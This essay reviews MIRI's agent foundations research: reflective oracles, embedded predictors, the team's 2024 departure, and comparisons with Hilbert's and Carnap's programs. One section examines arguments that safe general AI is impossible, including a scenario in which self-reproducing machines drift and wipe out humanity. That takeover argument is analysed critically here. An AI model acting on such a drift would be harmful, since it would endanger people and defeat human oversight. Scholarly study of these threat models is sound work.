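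It is hard to find a large class of strategies that makes this possible, because when players spread their beliefs over a class, their best responses to those beliefs must also belong to it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, repeat a small example from Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round has passed or someone has defected, then defects forever. A player who is fairly sure that the opponent will stop cooperating after round 10 does best to stop after round 9, which is another strategy in the class. With richer classes, the best responses usually fall outside the class. Adding them changes what the players believe, which changes their best responses again.

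AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has this problem. It forecasts with Solomonoff's predictor and chooses the actions that maximize its expected reward. But that predictor covers only worlds that a program could generate, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so it excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs met, they might never learn to predict each other.

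Giving AIXI an ordinary oracle does not let it reason about a world that contains it. AIXI could then consider worlds that use the oracle, but computing its own forecasts would require something stronger than that oracle. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises with any oracle that never randomizes.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle instead, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agent considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. They proved that a program with the same access can carry out the agent's best policy. Each agent therefore considers environments that contain other such agents, so it has a grain of truth about them.

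For this to work, the oracle has to handle programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 30% and 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the remaining 20% between the two outputs, so it treats the probability of a 1 as some fixed number between 30% and 50%. This gives every program output probabilities that add up to 100%, which ordinary computation cannot do.

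Leike and his co-authors also proved that some agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in games they do not know in advance. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This randomness makes the agents explore, whereas a purely Bayesian agent that wrongly believes an action is dangerous might never try it and so never learn that it is safe.

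The 2016 paper was an unusually clear example of a useful byproduct. MIRI had wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and the paper contained the kind of class game theorists had sought for over twenty years.

But Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The earlier paper concentrated on Thompson sampling, while Kalai and Lehrer's players are purely Bayesian. The 2025 paper constructs the class of strategies explicitly and proves that Bayesian players who know the game they are repeating come close to playing an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. The paper also gives a more complete proof of the result about unknown games,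 which covers players who at first do not know that other players exist.

### Two impossibility results

Several theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar's 1997 theorem assumes that for each randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a strategy that never randomizes and always picks an action the randomized one has a reasonable chance of picking. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this assumption. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the tth program on a list of all programs will probably do, and then does the opposite. Every strategy that never randomizes is on the list, so for each one there is a round in which this strategy is certain to act differently.

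In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young made a different argument. If someone adds a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, a player's two actions will almost never be exactly equally good, so rational players will not randomize. If they don't randomize, either they fail to predict each other or one passes up a certain win.

Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theorem does not cover payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also count programs that never finish in different ways, and this freedom is enough to make the two actions exactly equally good. This answers the mathematical objection but makes the result look fragile. The players randomize only because the oracle makes their options exactly tied, and it is hard to see what would create such ties for real agents.

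### Agents that predict their own actions

The reflective version of AIXI can model agents as capable as itself, but it still treats itself as separate from its environment. Its hypotheses predict what it will observe after each action, but not which action it will take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) removes this separation. The paper's agents consider hypotheses called "universes", which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations. Each agent therefore predicts its own actions too, and treats each action it takes as evidence about the rest of the universe.

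This matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, one of the cases Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory to handle. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* play a Nash equilibrium, so they betray the copy. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice expects the copy to do the same, so it can cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues support this with a theorem about simplicity. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A description of a universe in which the agent meets a copy of itself needs to include that program only once, so it takes little more than 1,000 bits. If the agent instead meets an unrelated opponent whose program is the same length, the description takes about 2,000. Solomonoff's method halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so it strongly favors universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and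 colleagues prove that some link of this kind between an agent and its environment exists whichever programming language one uses to measure simplicity.

This explains why an ideal predictor would believe that similar agents act alike, but not whether an agent should cooperate because of that belief. A defender of the standard causal method can accept all these probabilities and still say that betraying the copy is better, because the choice doesn't affect what the copy does.

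These agents also need a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways. The first builds directly on reflective oracles, in what they describe as a minimal extension of the earlier results. The second instead uses a new kind of oracle that answers questions only about the forecasts of a single predictor. That predictor is a weighted average of all programs that use the new oracle, with a limit on how often they can consult it. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such a self-consistent predictor exists.

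The new oracle does not have to assign output to programs that never finish, but it requires all agents to start with the same prior probabilities and limits how many steps ahead they can plan. Agents that plan further and more accurately over time still converge to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because those beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened after actions nobody took.

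Meulemans and colleagues also showed that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never learn to act well, even with a grain of truth. The result disproved a 2023 conjecture about Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

An agent inside a large world cannot model all of it, so it also matters whether the agent can learn only the predictable parts. Kusum's example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable rule. Earlier work had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this repetition, although a modified version succeeds.

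A predictor with a reflective oracle provably learns the pattern. The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on every second bit and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the others. Programs that use the oracle can access those forecasts, so this hypothesis is among the predictor's own. The predictor can therefore do worse than the hypothesis by at most a fixed total amount, which depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. The two make identical forecasts on the unpredictable bits, so the whole difference comes from the predictable ones. If the description takes 100 bits, including some fixed overhead, the predictor gives the correct repeated bit a probability below 1/2 at most 100 times, however long the sequence continues. Kusum extends the argument to rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is a 1 with probability between 60% and 80%".

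### What stays out of reach

No computer program can implement a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose one could answer all the oracle's questions correctly. Then we could write a second program that goes through the possible coin tosses to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often the first would answer yes to "Does the second program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" If the estimate is at least 50%, the second program outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. If it outputs 0, the first program should never answer yes, but it does so at least 40% of the time. If it outputs 1, the first program should always answer yes, but it does so less than 60% of the time. In both cases, the first program fails to answer the question correctly, so no such program can exist.

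Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce better and better approximations to such an oracle's answers, but with no known bound on their error. Wyeth and colleagues extended this to show that strategies that converge to equilibrium are also limit-computable. This is a large improvement on the original existence proof, which gave no method for computing an oracle. But an agent that has to act by a certain time cannot use an approximation of unknown quality.

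The players also have to share an oracle. For a program that does whatever the oracle predicts, one oracle may always answer yes and another always no, so agents with different oracles could make confident but incompatible predictions about each other. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

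Reflective oracles therefore put only part of the reasoner inside the world. Its decision rule is part of the environment, but the oracle that does the hardest part of its reasoning is not built from anything there. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the laws of physics have access to the same oracle. They present their agents as a first approximation that might help separate the problems caused by limited computing power from those caused by being part of the world.

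Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart to their ideal predictor in neural networks trained on records of agents that predict each other. Both make forecasts without simulating an endless chain of mutual predictions. However, the convergence theorems apply to the ideal predictor, which weighs every program in an infinite class, and do not imply that a network trained on finite data comes close to it.

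## In what sense agent foundations has failed

Engineers cannot yet use the theories in the last three sections to build a safe AI system, and in 2024 MIRI stopped supporting the team behind many of them. These are reasons to call agent foundations a failure. MIRI's decision does not show that the goal is unachievable, though, since an organization can give up on an achievable goal because it has run out of time or hope.

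### What MIRI gave up in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, who was then the executive director, wrote that a project had "largely failed". Some readers took this to mean agent foundations, but Soares meant a separate line of research that MIRI had started in 2017 and mostly kept secret. Its aim was to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. (Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors.)

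Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The project was also too slow for a field that Soares described as working under a deadline. Soares and some others still had hope for the theory, and a few staff members stayed to try to rescue it.

Agent foundations continued alongside this work. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. For example, the agent could be a driver, with the car as part of the world, or the driver and the car together. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Such a reasoner might assume only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time, and choose the bet with the best average result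 under the least favorable probability in that range.

### Why MIRI parted with the team

In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and policymakers had also reacted better than expected to warnings about extinction. Another reason for Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism about research was their view that people should find ways to become smarter before attempting alignment.

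MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had set up, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI said it had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They also praised the team's "stellar work". Nobody at MIRI said the reason was a flawed theorem or a proof that the goal was out of reach.

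One reader found the decision odd because MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and the benefit of a halt is that it gives people more time for work such as this research. A MIRI employee replied that the institute was open to supporting research that would become useful only after a halt, but that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep funding it. The employee still thought it was good that the field existed. So the deadline probably doesn't explain the whole decision, and MIRI's leaders also seem to have doubted that this research was the best use of any time they could gain.

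### Whether the ideas or the execution failed

Jessica Taylor, who worked on the agenda at MIRI and co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, later called it "unambiguously a failed project". She was judging what Yudkowsky called executable philosophy, the attempt to make philosophical ideas precise enough to use in writing programs, within years or decades. She did not mean MIRI's failure to build a friendly AI, which is not very informative because success was always unlikely. Probability theory and decision theory already capture much of common sense, and MIRI hired mathematicians and computer scientists to fill the gaps, including logical uncertainty. Taylor thinks they made some progress, particularly with logical induction, but did not come close to finishing.

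A commenter asked in what sense the project had failed. Taylor answered that MIRI had dropped the team and that very few people were still working on these problems. She accepted that someone might solve some of them in several decades, but many people in the field expect superintelligence sooner than that. Her verdict is therefore mostly about time and effort, and it could be correct even if every problem on the agenda has a solution.

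Taylor considers several possible causes of the failure. MIRI's starting ideas may have been mostly right, but its plan for completing them bad. Since about 2017, when the institute became more secretive, she had expected its technical research to fail, and others had doubted even earlier that a small technical team could complete the philosophy. Alternatively, the starting ideas may have been wrong. A third possibility, which the writer David Chapman believes, is that no formal system can cover good reasoning, because people need judgment to decide when a system applies and when to change it. Taylor thinks this view describes the current situation well but may not always be true, and that better concepts of agency might come from people trying to understand deep learning.

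*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) also criticizes the secrecy. Secret research gets less feedback, which Demski thinks slowed MIRI's work significantly, although some people there disagreed. Demski was also unsure what was supposed to happen if a secret project succeeded. But secrecy cannot explain the limits of logical induction or reflective oracles, because MIRI published both.

Some of Taylor's commenters defended the ideas. One said that about ten people would find it hard to do groundbreaking research in about ten years, and that the team did far better than anyone should have expected despite little management. Another pointed out that people were trying to explain the world mathematically long before MIRI existed. One institute's failure to solve every open problem in a decade is weak evidence against that whole tradition.

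Other commenters blamed the ideas. One thought the world was too varied for mastery of one part to lead to mastery of the rest. Another thought that MIRI had underestimated how much computation it takes to draw conclusions from first principles, and had failed to scale its ideal reasoners down to realistic ones. This second explanation fits the results best. The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run, no program can implement a reflective oracle, and Critch's theorem about limited proof searches doesn't provide a fast way to search. Better management would not obviously have changed any of this. But researchers often solve the ideal case first because it is easier, so the lack of practical versions after ten years does not mean that none are possible.

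In 2025 a prospective donor asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how the institute could tell. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", saying that it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that an ambitious research push around 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, so the praise was not simply loyalty to everything MIRI had done.

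The employee did not say which ideas had spread or who had used them, so the claim is hard to check, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less impressed in 2016. But the claim is compatible with Taylor's verdict, since the team may have given people useful concepts for thinking about agents without completing the theory it set out to build.

### Limit results without a Gödel

Gödel's second theorem rules out the consistency proof Hilbert wanted, if finitary reasoning fits inside Peano arithmetic. Agent foundations also has impossibility results, such as the Löbian obstacle, Sawin and Demski's theorem about starting probabilities, and the proof that no program can implement a reflective oracle. But each rules out only a particular design or demand, and in each case researchers have found a weaker one that the result allows.

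None of these theorems affects the broader goal of Soares and Fallenstein, which was to know exactly why we should expect a system to do what its designers want. One reason is that nobody has stated this goal precisely enough to refute it. Hilbert's claim was about definite objects, rows of symbols that either end in 0 = 1 or do not, but there is no comparable definition of an aligned agent. To prove that alignment is impossible, someone would first have to define it, which is much of what agent foundations researchers were trying to do.

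In *Agent foundations*, a practitioner makes a related comparison with computer science. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking reality again. Agent foundations has not reached that stage, so it isn't very reassuring that nobody has proved its goal impossible.

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that an impossibility proof would have to establish one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot keep copying or modifying itself in a way that lets people know the total chance of failure will stay low. The second is that nobody can know, with a low total chance of failure, that its decisions will stay tied to the consequences its programmers intended.

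Löb's theorem establishes neither, because Yudkowsky's conditions allow for a small risk. Suppose an AI's first change to itself has a 1 in 2,000 chance of corrupting its goals, and each later change has half the chance of the one before. These chances (1/2,000, 1/4,000, 1/8,000 and so on) add up to less than 1/1,000 however many changes the AI makes. An impossibility proof would have to show that no AI could reduce its risks like this, or that nobody could know that one had. Nobody has proved this or the opposite.

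### Hilbert as a warning

Some writers on AI safety think researchers should look much harder for a proof that safe general AI is impossible. They cite Hilbert, who declared "We shall know" a day after Gödel announced his incompleteness result, and compare safe general AI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy observed in 2021 that nobody had published a rigorous argument that people could control a general AI even in principle. One such essay notes that Open Philanthropy had bet tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists, and suggests spending a few million on the possibility that there isn't one.

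This seems like reasonable advice. Hilbert's confidence was not evidence that he was right, and the same goes for anyone determined to solve alignment. Agent foundations researchers have sometimes followed the advice on a smaller scale, as when they proved that something can meet the logical induction criterion. But the impossibility arguments offered so far are far weaker than Gödel's.

Undecidability arguments show that no mechanical method can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. If one could, it would also reveal whether any harmless program p ever stops, because we could test a second program that runs p and then does something harmful if p stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every p. But agent foundations researchers wanted to understand how to design a safe agent, which doesn't require a test that works on every program, because designers can choose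 a program they know how to check and reject everything else.

Other arguments are based on physical limits. An AI's sensors would miss most of what happens around it, and in a chaotic system a disturbance too small to measure can grow into a large one. So an AI could never predict or correct all the effects of its actions. This is true, but control rarely requires predicting or correcting every effect. A thermostat keeps a room at about 20°C without tracking individual air molecules. Even according to the essay, all control is incomplete, and what matters is whether we can achieve at least as much control as we need. None of the theorems about physical limits shows whether we can do so for AI.

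The most ambitious argument tries to establish that self-sufficient machines would eventually kill everyone, whatever goals they started with:

1. Machines that maintain and reproduce themselves are made of many parts, which vary.
2. Some variants happen to affect the world in ways that help them persist and spread, so they become more common.
3. Machines thrive in conditions that people cannot survive. Computer hardware, for instance, tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures.
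4. So over time the machines change the planet to suit themselves, and people die out.

If this argument worked, it would be a serious problem for agent foundations, because it does not assume that the AI has bad goals or makes a mistake in choosing its successor. But step 4 requires that nothing finds and removes the harmful variants fast enough. Computers can copy data with extremely few errors, and an AI that cared about people would have reason to watch for this drift. Whether it would catch the variants in time depends on how quickly they spread and how well it can detect them, and the essay gives no formal derivation of either.

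The conclusion is also about what becomes certain "over sufficient time". A catastrophe that is certain in the limit could be a trillion years away, which would hardly be a reason to call the AI unsafe. Logical induction has the same weakness, because its guarantees of good reasoning also hold in the limit.

### Who continues the work

More than a month after losing the job at MIRI, Demski had no new funding and had set up a Patreon page for monthly support from readers. One reader estimated that a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then offered. For comparison, MIRI as a whole expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, someone helping the team find a new host organization reported that most members would probably find one, but that they had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda.

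A few people still work on the old problems. The survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by Arb Research, lists 10 outputs for agent foundations that year and 4 for tiling agents. It lists another 10 for natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds could come to share the same concepts, and 6 for Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs. These total 30, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for finding recognizable concepts inside neural networks. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting models' outputs to make them behave better. The counts are rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic and one company complained that the titles listed for its work were not real.

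The field has regular meetings. According to Iliad's announcement, *Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, the third conference devoted to agent foundations was planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 places and sessions on topics such as decision theory and logical induction. Iliad planned a larger gathering for August in Berkeley, with more than 100 people who take a mathematical approach to alignment. Researchers can now submit papers to the *Alignment Journal*, which pays its reviewers. Kosoy is one of its senior editors, and Hutter and Christiano are advisers.

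Some of the interest comes from the UK government, whose AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project. The project's research agenda includes questions from Kosoy's work. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, instead of idealized ones like Solomonoff's predictor. In particular, it asks for a way of favoring simpler hypotheses that also lets an agent compute the best plan efficiently. MIRI's results lack this step from ideal to practical reasoners, and the institute says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

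University researchers have instead asked what any capable agent must contain. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls. But *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that this "model" can be trivial, since an agent may succeed at a simple task by always doing the same thing. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. An agent that does well enough at every goal in a sufficiently varied family of multi-step tasks must contain an accurate model of how its actions change the world.

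The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes releases a ball. An agent gets 100 pulls and chooses between two goals, getting at most k balls or getting more than k. For small k a capable agent chooses "more than k", and for large k it chooses "at most k". If it switches at around k = 70, the chance of a ball is about 70%, and the switch shows that the agent represents this chance. The theorem applies to trained neural networks as well as hand-written programs. But it assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can observe everything relevant, which is rarely true of real agents.

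Safety engineers may run into the field's problems too. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system whose safety they want to establish. A boundary that is too small leaves out risks they are responsible for, and one that is too large includes risks they can't control. It is hard to know where to draw the boundary around an AI agent that can write new programs and run them on other computers. Cartesian frames were an attempt to describe agents without assuming such a boundary.

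New organizations are also pursuing mathematical guarantees without continuing MIRI's agenda. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. Its founders want to define safety precisely and then invent mechanisms that provably achieve it, as cryptographers did for secrecy. They expect to prove impossibility results along the way and to use them to work out which problems to restate.

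How healthy agent foundations looks depends partly on what counts as part of it. Some researchers include singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks generalize from their training data, although it was not part of MIRI's 2014 plan. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that a startup called Resolution used AI agents to formalize a major theorem that this theory relies on. A researcher and the agents prepared a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory.

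## Whether the historical comparison is sound

The third premise of the defense is that agent foundations shares the features that made the programs in mathematics valuable. MIRI's researchers also drew historical comparisons, but mostly to people who had achieved what they set out to do.

### The precedents MIRI chose

According to the essay *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI's researchers picked problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. If nobody can write the program even then, some basic idea is probably missing. MIRI argues that people have often found such ideas long before they were needed. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had a theory of computation ready when computers arrived. Forty-six years before Deep Blue, Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfect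 chess. Andrey Kolmogorov put probability theory on a formal basis after centuries of attempts to formalize uncertainty had run into paradoxes.

MIRI considers probability theory a particularly good analogy. AI researchers use the theory to understand the systems they build, even though nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. For example, they can check whether a system gives some hypothesis a starting probability of zero, in which case no evidence will raise that probability.

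In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares called the aim of its research "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. One of his examples is infinity. A child, or a good mathematician in 1700, might notice that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtract infinity from both sides, and conclude that 8 = 0. Georg Cantor's work explains the error by treating two collections as the same size if their members pair off. The whole numbers from 0 up pair off with those from 8 up (0 with 8, 1 with 9, and so on), so adding eight things need not change an infinite size. But taking one infinite collection away from another can leave eight things, none, or infinitely many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value. Students can now learn this without Cantor's talent. In a footnote, Soares lists the formal foundations of mathematics as another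 precedent.

These precedents support the claim that foundational research often succeeds, which was a natural argument for MIRI to make while it still hoped to succeed. Someone who thinks agent foundations has failed needs evidence that failed programs produce useful results, and Cantor's success is not evidence of that.

The examples also fit agent foundations less well than they seem to. Turing worked on an exact question from Hilbert. The rules of chess determine who has won. By the time Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, gamblers and insurers had been calculating probabilities for more than two centuries, so he could check the axioms against many accepted answers.

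### Which programs people remember

An anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* raised a more general problem with arguments from history. Most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, but people mainly hear about the exceptions. The same bias affects which failed programs people hear about. Historians write about Hilbert's program partly because so much came out of it, and few write about programs that failed and left nothing.

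Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments also end up forgotten, and nobody concludes that scientists should stop doing experiments. The success rate also matters less if the successes are big enough. Suppose one foundational program in fifty repays its cost a thousand times over and the rest repay nothing. Someone who funded all fifty would get back twenty times what they spent. This is a good reason to fund foundational research in general. But any one program would still have only a 2% chance of succeeding, and the defense of agent foundations is supposed to give a reason to expect something useful from this program.

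Programs that are not famous for their results are also useful comparisons. In 1937 the London biologist Joseph Woodger published *The Axiomatic Method in Biology*, which used the notation of *Principia Mathematica* to build a theory of organisms from relations such as "part of" and "before in time". Alfred Tarski, one of the best logicians alive, contributed an appendix. Few biologists learned the notation, and molecular biology developed without it. Woodger had the logicians' tools and Tarski's help, so good tools and talented people can't be the whole reason Hilbert's program left so much behind.

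### Carnap's inductive logic

Rudolf Carnap spent much of the 1940s and 1950s trying to develop an inductive logic. Deductive logic determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and Carnap wanted inductive logic to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, as a number between 0 and 1. His program is closer to agent foundations than Hilbert's was, because Carnap, like MIRI's researchers, wanted a mathematical account of good reasoning.

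One family of Carnap's rules applies to drawing balls from an urn that contains white and black balls. If w of the first n balls were white, the probability that the next one is white is:

- (w + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The number λ (lambda) sets how slowly the reasoner learns from experience. After eight white balls in ten draws, the probability it assigns to the next ball being white is 80% if λ is 0, 75% if λ is 2, and about 53% if λ is 100. Logic alone does not determine which λ is right.

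Nelson Goodman raised a deeper objection in 1946 and later gave it a famous form. Suppose λ is 2 and all ten emeralds examined so far were green. The rule gives the next one an 11/12 chance, about 92%, of being green. Now call an emerald "grue" if it is green and is first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and is not examined before 2100. All ten emeralds were also grue, so the rule gives the next one a 92% chance of being grue. If the next emerald is not examined before 2100, it can be grue only by being blue. The rule therefore makes it 92% likely to be green and 92% likely to be blue. Carnap could restrict the rule to simple properties such as green, but then he needed a reason from outside logic for counting green as simple and grue as complicated.

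In 1963 Hilary Putnam tried to prove that the whole project was impossible. As Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains, Putnam set two conditions for a satisfactory rule of prediction. In simplified form, they are:

- The rule eventually learns every pattern that a computer could generate, so that after enough examples it always gives the correct next symbol a probability above 50%.
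- A computer can calculate the rule's predictions.

No rule that a computer can run will learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. Given any such rule, a computer can use it to write a sequence of 0s and 1s that the rule fails to predict. At each place, the computer calculates the rule's probability for a 1, then writes 0 if that probability is above 50% and 1 otherwise. The rule therefore never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 50%. Turing had used much the same argument to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

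Putnam gave the example of a law that the prime-numbered places in a sequence are red. He argued that scientists could discover this pattern if it were there, so a theory of their reasoning should be able to as well. Carnap answered that his published methods did not assume that observations come in any particular order. He also wanted to count only regularities in which each observation depends on a few just before it, and he thought no physicist would take a law like Putnam's seriously.

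Ray Solomonoff, who had discussed induction with Carnap at the University of Chicago, took up the project in 1964. He described the problem in Carnap's terms, as finding the degree to which a long sequence of symbols confirms that a certain symbol comes next. He added Church and Turing's notion of computability. His predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

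A computer might still approximate Solomonoff's predictions. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines this possibility, which depends on a version of the theory that Leonid Levin made rigorous. In Levin's version, a computer can approximate the probability of any sequence from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. But the predicted chance that the next symbol is a 1 is a ratio, the probability of the sequence with a 1 added divided by the probability of the sequence so far. If the estimate of the first probability stays at 0.02 while the estimate of the second rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the prediction drops from 50% to 40%. A variant of Putnam's argument proves that no computer can approximate the predictions from below. Anyone who wants to use the approximations has to stop calculating at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable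 predictor, to which Putnam's original argument applies.

Solomonoff's work was nevertheless fruitful. It made Solomonoff one of the three independent founders of algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It was also the basis for AIXI, and Soares and Fallenstein took Solomonoff's predictor as their starting point for realistic world-models. So agent foundations partly descends from Carnap's program. More recently, researchers have turned to Solomonoff's theory to help explain why deep learning works.

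Sterkenburg doubts that researchers will learn much from Solomonoff's predictors. These favor sequences that short programs can produce, and many people think this justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. But the same set of predictors can be defined equivalently without mentioning program length. The proof that they learn every computable pattern requires only that each pattern start with some positive weight, so it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. The choice of programming language also affects which programs are short, and two of the predictors can give the same sequence very different probabilities.

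Carnap's program therefore left a limit result and one important successor, but no rule that people can use to weigh evidence. Most Bayesian philosophers now think rationality governs how people should revise their probabilities but not which ones they should start with, so they have given up much of what Carnap wanted. This legacy is more modest than Hilbert's, and Carnap's subject is closer to that of agent foundations.

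### Comparing the programs feature by feature

Hilbert's goal was unusually precise. People disagreed over the word "finitary" but otherwise knew what would count as achieving it. Carnap's goal was vaguer, so Putnam had to supply conditions for success, and Carnap could reject one of them. Soares wrote in the 2018 update that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and admitted that MIRI could not yet name the alignment problem precisely. But some smaller problems on MIRI's agenda were as exact as any of Hilbert's, such as whether an agent that acts only on proofs can approve its own copy.

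The mathematicians could also check their theories against mathematics that already existed. If Frege's definitions had implied that 7 + 5 = 13, everyone would have rejected the definitions and kept arithmetic. Parts of agent foundations have similar test cases. Nearly everyone agrees that an unknown digit of π has about a 10% chance of being a 7, and that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues could test logical induction against these judgments. People agree much less about whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and decision theory remains less settled. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that some parts of the field resemble mathematics much more than others do.

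Logicians also had the advantage of being able to prove that Hilbert's plan had failed. From the early 1930s they knew which goals to give up, and the proof gave them new methods. Someone who gives up on the broader goal of agent foundations does not learn whether or why it is out of reach.

Many of the people who benefited most from Hilbert's program were outside his school, including Gödel, Turing, Church, Post and, decades later, Milner. Carnap's influence on computing came much more through one person, Solomonoff. MIRI had three researchers when it published *MIRI's Approach*, and it looked for "uncrowded" problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address. This is a sensible way for a small institute to avoid duplicating other people's work, but it tends to select problems that few outsiders are trying to solve, and outsiders produced much of the value that came from the byproducts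 of the programs in mathematics.

### Whether rationality has a precise theory

The comparison with mathematics also assumes that a precise theory of rational agents exists. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about this dispute, traces the phrase "realism about rationality" to the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who introduced it in September 2018. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a short equation for it because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its environment.

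Realists think rationality is more like momentum. They find it natural to think there is one ideal decision theory, or that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo was doubtful, partly because human intelligence is messy and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that anyone has built.

Abram Demski replied that rationality may well be more like fitness, but this matters less than Ngo thought. Biologists were right to want a theory of evolution even though fitness is messy. They have also built on the concept, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski thought a theory of agents could be worth having in the same way.

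Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, was less optimistic about what people can build on an imprecise theory. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the machine adds. Other programmers can then rely on that program, and so on up. An imprecise concept has exceptions that everyone has to keep in mind, so it can't support many further layers. Shah also pointed out that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would do better to study what happens when an animal takes one than to study what makes animals fit. The wiki page presents the main argument as three premises:

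1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real general AI systems are at least two levels above mathematical theories of rational agents.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

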